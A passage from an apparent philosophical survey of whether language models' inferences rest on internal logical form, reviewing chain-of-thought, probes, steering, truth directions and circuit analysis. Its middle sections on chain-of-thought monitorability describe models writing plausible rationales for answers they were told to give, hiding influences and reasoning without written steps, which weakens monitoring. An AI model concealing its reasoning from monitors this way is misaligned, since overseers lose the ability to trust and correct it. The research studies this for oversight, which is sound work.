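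The 96.3% agreement in the second experiment may not show that GPT-4's rules and labels come from a common internal representation, as Loo and colleagues infer. GPT-4 wrote the rule first, so it could have used the rule in its own reply to label the objects. Its accuracy on the simpler rules also fell from 98.7% to 93.4% when it had to state them, which suggests that writing the rule changed how it labelled the objects. If GPT-4 did use the written rule, we can explain a label without mentioning any internal representation. For example, if it had written "large or blue" and the object was blue, the label follows from the written rule.

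### When premises and steps are outputs

Models now routinely write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. Like GPT-4's rules, it is additional output that an output-level explanation can use. We have only the premises and the answer when a model answers immediately. But if it first writes that Jane isn't watching, that this leaves only the other alternative, and that John must therefore be reading, we can check whether each sentence follows from the ones before it.

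Written reasoning divides a long inference into short ones, but the network still has to make each short inference to get from one line to the next. For example, a model that has written "P or Q" and "not P" still has to produce Q to complete the argument.

The clearest example of checking the steps comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for stating mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel uses basic axioms to verify that the logic has no gaps.

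The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof as correct after using several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that the main theorems depend on only three standard axioms.

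So the hypothesis follows from the axioms, and nobody had to examine Claude's activations to establish this. The checkers would have accepted the same 17 million lines if Claude had planned the proof from the start, found it by trial and error, or combined ideas from papers it had read. They established the relational claim defined in the first section but did not test the explanatory one, so a mathematician would learn little from them about why Claude tried one approach and not another. ENTER.CO quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who said soon afterwards that no human understood the proof yet.

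A finished proof is also a poor record of how someone found it, because it leaves out the failed attempts and puts the steps in logical order. Mint reports that Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages. He said he had announced the proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

Lean's kernel is very close to the mechanism Fodor described, since it accepts or rejects a step by the form of the formulas alone. Claude wrote formulas that the kernel accepted. This shows that Claude can produce text with the right logical form, but leaves open whether its internal states have that form too.

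Checking can help explain a model's output if it affects what the model writes next. Suppose a model submits each draft of a proof to Lean and revises any draft that fails. If a step in the final proof hadn't followed, Lean would have rejected it and the final text would have been different. Whether each step follows therefore affects the output, and we can explain this by citing only the drafts and the checker. This explains why the final proof is valid, but not how the model came up with the drafts.

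### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Neither Lean nor a human reader can tell from a written argument whether a valid step influenced the model's conclusion. Suppose a user poses a difficult logic problem and adds that a professor thinks the answer is "yes", and the model writes a flawless argument for "yes". The argument may have led the model to that answer, or the model may have adopted the professor's answer and then looked for an argument. The text is the same in both cases. Loo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others, which found that models could write plausible explanations for whatever answer their instructions told them to choose.

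Writing out steps can affect a model's answers. In the experiment by Bertolazzi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B labeled 61% of valid arguments with false conclusions as valid when it answered immediately, and 93% when it wrote out its reasoning. To find out which sentences helped, we could stop the model halfway, change a line and let it continue. If we replace "So John is reading a book" with "So John is not reading a book" and the final answer changes too, the answer depends on that line. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it in another way or corrected the error. To tell which, we would have to read what it writes next.

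Researchers have mainly studied the related question of how much a reader can learn about a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. They call this monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applies six tests of monitorability to 12 models. In one, the experimenters add hints about the answers to difficult science questions. A second model then reads the reasoning, without the final answer, and tries to tell whether the hint influenced the first model. In another, the second model tries to identify the theorems the first model applied.

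These two tests concern different things. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes "influence", or why a model gave an answer, from "process", or the steps it took to get there. As the title suggests, a model may need to write out its reasoning to solve a problem and still not reveal a particular influence in what it writes. Someone could therefore correctly identify every step in the Jane and John argument but still be wrong about why the model gave its answer.

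Even so, written reasoning is useful evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that looking for misbehaviour in a model's reasoning can be far more effective than looking only at its actions and final answers. It also warns that changes in training could make this evidence less reliable.

Training can also make written reasoning more reliable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its answer. For example, if a reader considers "yes" and "no" equally likely before seeing the reasoning, the reader has one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning raises the probability of one answer to 0.9, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied about 0.53 bits. The method improved monitorability in three models after other training had made their reasoning less informative.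 In models without that problem, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

However, text can predict an answer without causing it. If a network's answer is already fixed as "yes" before it writes an argument for "yes", the argument will still predict the answer well. A high score on this measure therefore supports the claim that the written steps explain the answer only if changing the steps would also change the answer.

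### Reasoning that models don't write down

An explanation based on written steps also requires the model to write them. Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well OpenAI's models reason without writing anything before the answer. Models that predicted text better after pretraining, as shown by lower perplexity, reasoned better without written steps. Some changes to the network's design also helped.

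Wang, Low and colleagues also measured how well models can follow instructions about the content of their written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or actions, can increase this ability, and so can training on text that other models wrote. The more a model can control its reasoning text, the less safely we can assume that the text records how it reached the answer. The researchers call the two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but conclude from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

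*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a December 2026 post by the LessWrong author draganover, presents further evidence that models that predict text better also do more of this unwritten reasoning. The post also mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through some of its layers repeatedly and so can do more work on a problem before it writes the next token.

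An output-level explanation has fewer sentences to cite when a model writes out fewer steps. If an older model has to write all ten steps of a problem, we can check each step, change it, and see what happens to the answer. If a newer model solves the problem at once, we can still vary the premises and test whether its answers match what the premises entail, as Wang and Shi did with single steps. But many sequences of steps lead from the same premises to the same conclusion, so we can't tell from the answers which one the model followed, or whether it went through anything like a sequence of steps at all.

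## What can be read from a model's activations, and changed there

When a model answers without writing out any steps, researchers can still record the activations it computes along the way. They train probes to predict properties of the input from these activations, and they change the activations to see how that affects the output.

### Training and testing a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations carry the information that a conclusion follows from its premises. We give the model a few thousand arguments, half of them valid, and record the activations of one layer at the last token of each. If the layer has 4,096 numbers, each argument yields a list h of that length. A linear probe consists of 4,096 weights, w, and a constant, b. The probability it gives to the argument's being valid is

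σ(w·h + b),

where w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b but leaves the model alone. We then test the probe on arguments that were not in its training data. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) follows this procedure, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. One of its probes predicts whether a step in an arithmetic problem adds, subtracts or multiplies.

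A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, but not that the model uses it. The information may be a by-product that doesn't affect the model's output.

A probe may also detect something other than the property it is named for. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) points out that researchers often take deductive and inductive questions from different datasets. A probe that seems to detect the kind of reasoning may therefore be detecting vocabulary or layout. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a probe for valid reasoning, trained on solutions that the model had judged correctly. The researchers then applied it to solutions in which invalid reasoning led to the right answer. As the model considered such a solution for longer, the probe's output tended to shift towards reflecting the correctness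 of the answer.

### When the answers hide the information

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small Qwen model (0.6 billion weights) whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did. The others each differed from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning, usually an added or removed negation. The model answered "yes" to all 1,200.

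A probe on the model's activations did much better. It scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than a randomly chosen invalid one 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on an argument structure that was not in its training data.

Villuri and colleagues also looked at the margin, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". If "yes" gets 0.6 and "no" gets 0.2, the margin is ln 3, or about 1.10. A model restricted to these two words outputs "yes" whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 4.0 and 3.2, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.6 and 2.1. The model outputs "yes" for all four, although the valid ones have higher margins. Moving the threshold from zero to 2.93, roughly the value they fitted, makes all four answers correct. On the real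 data, this raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it lowered the margins as a group.

Larger models did not have this problem:

| Size of Qwen model | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when restricted to "yes" or "no" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Chance that the margin ranks a valid conclusion above an invalid one | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
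| The same chance for the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

A model's outputs include the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations, so the margin is an output. An explanation based on outputs can therefore use most of the information the probe found, even in the small model that always said "yes". We need the activations only to explain the difference between the last two rows, which is very small in the larger models.

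Some of what the probe detected had little to do with inference. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the input, a probe on the small model still scored 0.82, presumably because many of the altered conclusions were implausible on their own. The premises mattered more when the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one but swapped their roles. In those cases, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

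In another task, the model had to determine where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid, and the proposed position alone didn't indicate the answer. For paths of four to six moves, the probe scored only 0.58. So training a probe to find the right answer in a model's activations doesn't guarantee that it will.

*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) reports a similar gap in the newer Qwen3.5 models, where probes easily decode correct answers that the output scores don't reflect. It argues that shifting the overall balance of answers is not enough to close the gap, so a misplaced threshold may not explain every case.

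### From information to use, and from use to form

Researchers test whether a model uses some information by changing that information in the model's activations. In steering, they add a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations, h → h + αv, and let the remaining layers run as usual. In ablation, they remove the variation along that direction. If the output changes as predicted, and an equal change along a random direction has no such effect, the model's output depends on something in the chosen direction.

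The four-number toy system would pass both kinds of test, even though no part of its state stands for "or". After the premise "P or Q", its state is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0). The zero at the end shows that the system accepts the premise. We can undo the acceptance by setting all four numbers to ¼. When "not P" then arrives, the state becomes (0, 0, ½, ½), and the system gives "John is reading a book" a probability of 0.5 instead of 1, as we expected.

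Logical form also requires separable parts for P, Q and "or", and processing that responds to how those parts are arranged. If Q is "John is reading a book", the part for Q would have to be the same in "P or Q", "not Q" and "if Q then P".

We could test this by replacing parts of the state. Suppose R is "Ann is cooking". If we replace the part for Q with the part for R from another sentence's state, and then give the model "not P", it should conclude that Ann is cooking. If we instead replace the part for "or" with the part for "and", the model should treat "not P" as contradicting what it had accepted.

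A part can be changed even if it has no activation of its own. In the simplified version of Smolensky's scheme, (8, 2) stood for a lover coded as 5 and a loved one coded as 3. Adding 2 × (1, 1) gives (10, 4), which changes the lover to 7 and leaves the loved one at 3.

*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to finding parts of this kind. It proposes that the distance between two entities' vectors shows whether the entities are related, and the direction from one to the other shows how. For example, if Jane is at (1, 2) and John at (4, 2), the difference (3, 0) might mean "is to the left of". Ann at (2, 5) would then also be to the left of Tom at (5, 5). Diego-Simón and colleagues recovered such structures from a range of models given text about family trees, metro maps and other simple situations. Their probes also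 worked for new entities and new types of relation, though less well for larger structures. Changing the relevant activations shifted the models' predictions.

This is evidence that entities and relations keep their identity across combinations. But maps also represent relations by distance and direction, and they have no symbol for "or" or "not", so we can't tell from this result whether the models' states are more like sentences or maps.

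### A small subspace for judging arguments

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of directions that a model needs in order to judge an argument. Their arguments apply a rule such as "If the desk is cool, then it is pink" to a fact about the desk. There are four basic forms:

- The desk is cool, so it is pink (valid).
- The desk is not pink, so it is not cool (valid).
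- The desk is pink, so it is cool (invalid).
- The desk is not cool, so it is not pink (invalid).

Each of the four forms has a second version in which the rule ends with a negation ("then it is not pink"), making eight forms in all. Kean and Boix-Adsera combined these with 14 ways of wording the argument, 48 sets of content and two vocabularies, one of ordinary words and one of invented words. That gives 8 × 14 × 48 × 2 = 10,752 arguments. They dropped 32 arguments in which a noun and a verb shared a stem. The model had to answer "1" for valid and "2" for invalid.

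Researchers kept the variation along a few directions in a layer's activations and replaced everything else with average values. Suppose a layer has three activations that average (1, 1, 1), and an argument produces (4, 2, 0). Keeping only the first direction gives (4, 1, 1), and removing only that direction gives (1, 2, 0). The researchers used a search procedure to find the directions they could keep with the least change to the model's output probabilities.

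Two directions out of 4,096 at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one out of 3,840 at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B, were enough for the models to judge the arguments. With only these directions retained, the models still judged at least 96% of the arguments correctly on average, including arguments with invented words and wordings that the search had not used. They did no better than chance on questions about general knowledge, working memory and arithmetic. When Kean and Boix-Adsera removed only these directions, accuracy on the arguments fell to about 50%, while performance on the other tasks hardly changed.

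Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest that they have located a "core machinery for logic". But the earlier layers ran unchanged, so the models could have computed whether the arguments were valid before the layer in question, and the subspace could carry only the result. The probes could detect validity almost perfectly by layer 21 of Qwen, which fits this reading. In Gemma, however, the activations clustered by the four argument forms, which suggests that they carried more than validity. Even so, one or two numbers per token leave little room for separate parts standing for "the desk is cool", "if" and "it is pink".

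Removing the subspace at these layers left the models able to answer general-knowledge questions in the same 1/2 format, so it doesn't just store the choice between "1" and "2". But in the last layer tested in Qwen, removing the corresponding subspace ruined answers in the 1/2 format and didn't affect answers in an A/B format. By that layer, the subspace seems to control the choice of label.

Tacit knowledge requires a common cause for inferences that share a pattern. Removing the subspace affected the models' verdicts with ordinary and invented words alike, so those verdicts seem to depend on a common factor rather than on a separate association for each pair of sentences. But the figures combine all the argument forms, so they aren't evidence of a separate rule for modus ponens.

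Asking the model to complete an argument instead of judging one would help clarify the subspace's role. If the model could still work out that the desk is pink with the subspace removed, the subspace would matter only for judging validity. On a task that required working through several "all" statements, the model did worse both when Kean and Boix-Adsera kept only the subspace and when they removed it, so multi-step deduction probably uses this subspace and others.

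### The operation or only the label

"The engineer did not complete the project" and "The engineer abandoned the project" both contradict "The engineer completed the project", but in different ways. In *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026) asked whether models represent the operation that produces a contradiction or only the label "contradiction".

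They used 1,800 pairs of inputs. The premise might be "The company hired three new engineers last month", followed by a hypothesis that it entails, "The company hired new engineers". In the other member of the pair, one operation changes the hypothesis:

| Operation | Changed hypothesis | Label assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The company did not hire new engineers. | Contradiction |
| Antonymy | The company fired new engineers. | Contradiction |
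| Quantification | The company hired no new engineers. | Contradiction |
| Abstraction | The company hired new staff. | Neutral |
| Specification | The company hired new software engineers. | Neutral |
| Co-hyponymy (a different member of the same category) | The company hired new designers. | Neutral |

Aljaafari and colleagues subtracted the activations for the original input from those for the changed one. A classifier could use the difference to identify which of the six operations they had applied. Its accuracy ranged from 85% to nearly 100%, depending on the model and component, where chance is 17%. Some of this accuracy came from the labels. The classifier identified the operation 54% of the time when every example was labelled "contradiction" and 66% of the time when every example was labelled "neutral". Chance was 33% in both cases.

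The activations therefore carry information about more than the label. But the operations also put different words into the input, so a classifier could tell negation from antonymy by detecting a trace of the word "not". A better test would express the same operation in several ways, such as "did not hire", "failed to hire" and "it is false that the company hired".

Steering added the average change in activations that an operation produced to the activations for unchanged inputs. At the most effective strength and layer, the negation direction changed the answer to "contradiction" in 96% of cases for Phi-3 and 56% for Qwen3-1.7B, but only 6% for Qwen2.5-3B. No direction had a noticeable effect on Gemma3-4B, even though its activations distinguished the operations more clearly than any other model's. Whether a property can be read from a model's activations is therefore a poor guide to whether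 changing that property there will control the model.

A direction obtained from negation might still work by indicating "contradiction" in general. The directions for operations and labels overlapped heavily, and the label directions accounted for 88% of the variation in the activation differences. But Aljaafari and colleagues found that directions seldom affected examples of other operations, and did so no more often when the two operations shared a label. Because they averaged these effects over all layers, including those where steering does little, they might have missed a shared effect that occurs in only a few.

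### Directions for truth

Other researchers have looked for a direction that shows whether a model treats a sentence as true. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues published a method that doesn't need to be told which sentences are true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, explain how it works. Researchers give the model a sentence and its negation, and the probe assigns them values p⁺ and p⁻. Training looks for a direction that makes the following quantity small on average:

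(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes the two values for not adding up to 1, as the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Values of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. The loss is zero for values of 1 and 0, but also for 0 and 1, so the method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true".

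A direction in a model's activations can give a sentence and its negation opposite values without representing truth. It might instead represent what most people believe, or what a character in the text believes. Schouten and colleagues cite a proof by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues that for any probe trained to find such a direction, there is an arbitrary one with the same loss.

In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this method and one by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that trains a probe on sentences labelled true or false. Both failed in basic ways. In particular, as Schouten and colleagues report, the probes did not work reliably on negated sentences, even when the training data included some.

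Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that truth varies along two directions. One separates true sentences from false ones in general, and the other does so with the opposite sign for negated sentences. In a simplified version, each sentence has two coordinates:

| | Ordinary sentence | Negated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
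| False | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A probe that uses only the first coordinate gets every sentence right, while one that uses only the second gets every ordinary sentence right and every negated sentence wrong. Training data without negated sentences therefore gives no reason to prefer the first coordinate. This accounts well for the failures of probes trained only on ordinary sentences, but less well for the failures of probes trained on negated ones too.

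A truth direction gives a value to a whole sentence. The sentence "P or Q" could have a high value whether the model represents it with separate parts or as a set of possible cases, so these findings don't show whether the model's internal states have logical forms.

Schouten and colleagues tested whether truth directions play a part in inference. Some of their prompts stated that it was correct to describe a picture as "Four children are playing in some water", then gave the hypothesis "The children are wet". Other prompts used facts from school science as premises. With those, one probe on Llama 2 7B gave hypotheses an average value of 0.50 without premises, 0.92 when the premises entailed them and 0.10 when the premises contradicted them. Irrelevant premises also affected the value, about half as much as relevant ones did.

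Schouten and colleagues then intervened on Llama 2 13B by moving its activations towards the "false" end of the direction while it processed the premises. The values of entailed hypotheses fell and those of contradicted hypotheses rose, by at most about ten percentage points. Whether the model treats a premise as true thus seems to affect how it treats the hypothesis. But they read the effect on the hypothesis from the same direction, so the experiment shows that one internal state affects another, not how much the model's answer would change.

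### Four criteria for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein set out what an internal representation would need to do before we could treat it as belief-like. They give four criteria:

- Accuracy: the representation usually marks sentences correctly on subjects where we would expect the model to know the truth.
- Coherence: the values it gives to related sentences fit together, so that it doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true.
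- Uniformity: we can read it in the same way across different subjects, such as geography and medicine.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied these criteria to probes on language models, including probes on single attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They found that large models did well on accuracy, and that steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour, which satisfies the criterion of use. Training the probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

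Coherence is the criterion most closely related to inference, and it needs careful testing. The method of Burns and colleagues selects a direction because it makes the values for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. If the direction also does this for new sentences, this shows that the pattern generalizes, but not that the model's beliefs are coherent in other ways. To test that, we would have to use relations that were not used to select the direction. For instance, we could read the values of the two premises about Jane and John and check whether the value of "John is reading a book" is as high as they require.

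None of the four criteria requires a representation to have parts, so a model could satisfy them all without having any states with logical form.

### Chalmers's thought log

We can use truth directions to learn how a model treats sentences we have chosen in advance. In the 2025 paper mentioned in the first section, Chalmers proposes a more ambitious programme of propositional interpretability, which would explain what AI systems do by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting to finish a task, or giving a claim a probability of 0.8.

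The main challenge Chalmers sets is "thought logging", building a system that records all of a model's relevant attitudes as they change. For the Jane and John example, the log might record that the model accepts "P or Q", then "not P", then takes on the goal of answering the user, and finally accepts Q. Researchers could search the log for a goal or belief that never appears in the model's answers.

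Existing methods provide only parts of such a log. Someone has to specify a proposition before a probe can test for it, so probes would miss a belief that nobody thought to test for. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are rarely active together, don't require propositions to be specified in advance. But they typically find features for concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than for claims. A chain of thought consists of whole sentences, but it may not record what led to the answer.

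A thought log would record what a model believes and wants without showing the form in which the model represents it. Even the toy system's log would contain the entry "P or Q".

### Which comes first

Most of these studies use entailment or contradiction before they examine any activations. Villuri and colleagues labelled each conclusion by whether it followed from the premises. Aljaafari and colleagues decided in advance which label each operation should produce. Schouten and colleagues needed to know which hypotheses the premises entailed before they could tell whether a probe had moved in the right direction. Burns and colleagues didn't use truth labels, but their training target relies on the fact that a sentence and its negation can't both be true.

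A probe is a list of weights, and the weights alone don't show whether it tracks validity or, for instance, sentence length. We interpret it by comparing its values with relations among sentences that we already recognize, so using it to define entailment would be circular. This might support treating entailment and incompatibility as primitive, as Brandom's approach suggests.

But this concerns the order in which we investigate, which may differ from the order in which we should explain. A neuroscientist looking for a brain area that responds to faces has to sort pictures into faces and other things first, but it doesn't follow that the category of faces is primitive in a theory of vision. Similarly, someone who believes in a language of thought could use the same labelled arguments as everyone else and claim that structured internal states explain why the model's answers match the labels.

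In some studies, the labels come from the logical form of the sentences, and entailment follows from that form. Kean and Boix-Adsera counted an argument as valid or invalid according to its form, and Villuri and colleagues took their valid conclusions from formal derivations. One could also derive the labels from the conditions under which each sentence is true. So the studies depend on some standard of good inference, but not on a particular account of what that standard rests on.

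Some methods rely on the relations less than others. The only objective of Kean and Boix-Adsera's search was to preserve the model's own output probabilities, so it would have run the same way if nobody had known which arguments were valid. It revealed clusters in Gemma that matched the four argument forms, without using any information about those forms. The researchers still needed to understand validity to choose the arguments and to recognize what the clusters were.

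Researchers also rely only on their own judgement when they decide in advance how two sentences are related, and they can be mistaken. Aljaafari and colleagues label "The company hired new staff" as neutral, given that the company hired three new engineers. But a company that hires new engineers hires new staff, so the premise entails the hypothesis. An intervention that changed the model's answer to "neutral" would have counted as a success even though it made the answer wrong. Measuring the model's activations would not have been enough to reveal this mistake, which we can see by thinking about engineers and staff.

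## What circuit analysis shows about how models draw inferences

Probes and steering usually deal with one layer at a time. Researchers use circuit analysis to find out which components compute an answer and how information passes between them. If they can trace how a model gets from premises to conclusion, they may also learn whether any intermediate state has the form "P or Q".

### How researchers find a circuit

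Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's activations separately. To find the heads behind an inference, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers. For example, one prompt might contain the two premises about Jane and John and end with "So the busy one is", which makes "John" the right next word. In the other prompt, John is the one who is not reading, which makes "Jane" right.

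Suppose the margin, now comparing "John" with "Jane", is 3 for the original prompt and −3 for the changed one. In activation patching, the researchers run the original prompt again but replace one head's activations with those from the changed prompt. If the margin falls from 3 to 1, that head accounts for a third of the difference between the prompts. If it stays at 3, the head may be irrelevant, or other heads may produce the same effect.

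Next they test whether the selected heads are sufficient by running the original prompt with every other head fixed at its activations from the changed prompt. With no heads selected, the margin should be about −3. If the selected heads bring it back to 2.8, they restore 2.8/3, or 93%, of the original margin.

Mechanisms can also be described without circuits. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers in the 1990s studied small recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. They sorted the networks' activations into a few states and described how the network moved between them. This kind of description doesn't divide any state into parts.

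### Finding the rule, the fact and the answer

In *A Implies B*, Hong and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuit that language models use to solve a small problem in propositional logic. In one version, the rules are that A or B implies C, and that D implies E. The facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true. The model has to answer whether C is true, starting with the fact that proves it, so its first word should be "A". They studied that first word because the model has to find the right rule and the right fact before writing anything.

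They tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, which are small models by present standards, and put a few solved examples in each prompt. Mistral got about 70% of the "or" problems right and Gemma-2-9B about 83%. The changed prompt asked about E instead of C, which made "D" the right first word. In Gemma-2-9B, patching picked out 13 attention heads, which fell into four families:

- Rule-locating heads connect the letter in the question to the rule that ends with it. One of them put over 85% of its attention on the right letter in the rules.
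- Mover heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.
- Fact-processing heads attend to the relevant facts. One put about 60% of its attention on the correct one.
- Decision heads attend to the letter that the model should write.

The table shows how much of the original margin remained when only certain heads ran normally:

| Heads running normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
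|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

Each family is therefore necessary for the circuit to work. To check what the families do, Hong and colleagues also swapped the order of the two rules, which left the right answer the same but changed where the rule-locating heads had to attend. Patching in the information that determines where these heads attend made the models do worse, as one would expect if the heads then found the wrong rule.

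This is strong evidence that the heads affect the answer, but the circuit is incomplete. The two prompts contained different questions, so the method found heads that respond to the question. It would miss earlier components that process both prompts in the same way, and it never held the feed-forward blocks fixed. Hong and colleagues consider it an open problem to verify that a reasoning circuit is sufficient.

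We can also learn little about "or" from the experiments on the two smaller models, because those models were given only "or" problems. Heads that picked out a true fact from A and B would have been enough. Gemma-2-27B had to handle "and" as well. If A is true and B is false, the answer should start with A in an "or" problem but with B in an "and" problem, because B being false stops the rule from applying. When Hong and colleagues changed "or" to "and", they found two heads that attended to that word and strongly affected the answer.

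Of all Hong and colleagues' results, this comes closest to showing a separate part for "or". The models seem to do little with the rules until they reach the question, and then go back to the relevant words. The activations at "A", "or" and "B" are separate internal states that later attention heads respond to, so a defender of internal logical forms could reasonably call them a structured representation of "A or B". But their arrangement comes from the input sentence, and because Hong and colleagues mostly studied where heads attend, we don't know whether the model ever builds a new state with that form.

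A three-layer transformer trained only on these problems got every one right, but its components had less distinct roles. For a simple rule such as "D implies E", its second layer had already computed the answer. So two networks can compute the same correct answers in different ways.

### Syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium (2019) completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" by comparing its scores for C and B. Some attention heads raise the score for B, because "all A are" came before B in the first premise. Other heads detect that B has occurred twice, and one head then suppresses B. Later heads carry C to the end of the prompt, and C scores higher than B.

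The circuit was necessary and sufficient when the terms were letters, and it still worked with numbers, or with "each" in place of "all". With ordinary words, it was sufficient only if the premises were true. For arguments such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond", removing the circuit lowered performance, but the circuit alone couldn't restore it. Attention heads that carry knowledge of the world seem to interfere. Replacing "pilots" shouldn't affect the choice between "people" and "blond", but such replacements reduced the margin by an average of 0.66 with ordinary words, compared with about zero with letters.

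Kim and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a method that transfers to new content but doesn't involve abstract logical primitives. The method seems closer to "avoid the term that appeared twice" than to a rule about "all". The model might also choose C after "All A are B. Some B are C", even though it doesn't follow that all A are C. If it does, entailment explains the model's answers only within a narrow range of arguments.

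Several other small models showed similar suppression, although in Qwen 2.5 it happened at a different point in the text. The same GPT-2 circuit was necessary and sufficient for the three other valid forms of syllogism on which the model was right at least 60% of the time. But GPT-2 did badly on many forms, scoring only 4% on one, so we may learn little from this method about models that can handle them all.

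### Newer work

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral families reason in distinct phases, gather information at tokens that mark boundaries in the text, and keep retrieving the facts they need. The problems were symbolic and had at most two steps, so models might handle longer arguments in ordinary language differently.

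*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studied models that write out several steps. At each step, the model has to choose a premise, choose whether to add another, and then choose a rule. Most of the tokens the models were unsure about came at these choices. About 3% of the attention heads retrieved the facts and rules. Disabling the heads identified in the study made the models do much worse on two tests of deduction but only slightly worse on general knowledge.

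Entailment often can't explain which step comes first. In one case, a model could validly start from either A or F. It should choose A if the solved examples in the prompt explore all the nearby possibilities before going deeper, and F if they follow one line of reasoning as far as it goes. Some attention heads detect which strategy the examples follow. We could also explain the choice at the level of outputs by citing the examples, but the circuit shows how the examples affect the choice.

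### Matching a network to an algorithm

Circuit researchers usually find the important components first and then work out what they do. With causal abstraction, they start from a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that correspond to its variables. The basic test is the interchange intervention, in which researchers run the algorithm on one input but set a variable to the value it would have on another input. Activation patching does the same to a network. If matching interventions on the algorithm and the network always lead to the same output, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

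For the Jane and John example, we could propose an algorithm with two variables. "Denied" records whether the second premise denies the first or the second alternative. "Remaining" is the alternative that is left, and the algorithm outputs it. Take a second prompt: "Ann is cooking or Tom is sleeping. Tom is not sleeping." Here "denied" is "second" and "remaining" is "Ann is cooking". If we run the original prompt and copy values from this one, the algorithm predicts the following:

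| Value copied from the second prompt | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| None | John is reading a book |
| Denied | Jane is watching a show |
| Remaining | Ann is cooking |

Suppose we find directions in the model's activations for "denied" and, in a later layer, directions for "remaining". Copying the activations for "denied" should make the model output that Jane is watching a show, even though she isn't according to the prompt. If the model gives the predicted output in 93 of 100 such swaps, the interchange intervention accuracy is 93%.

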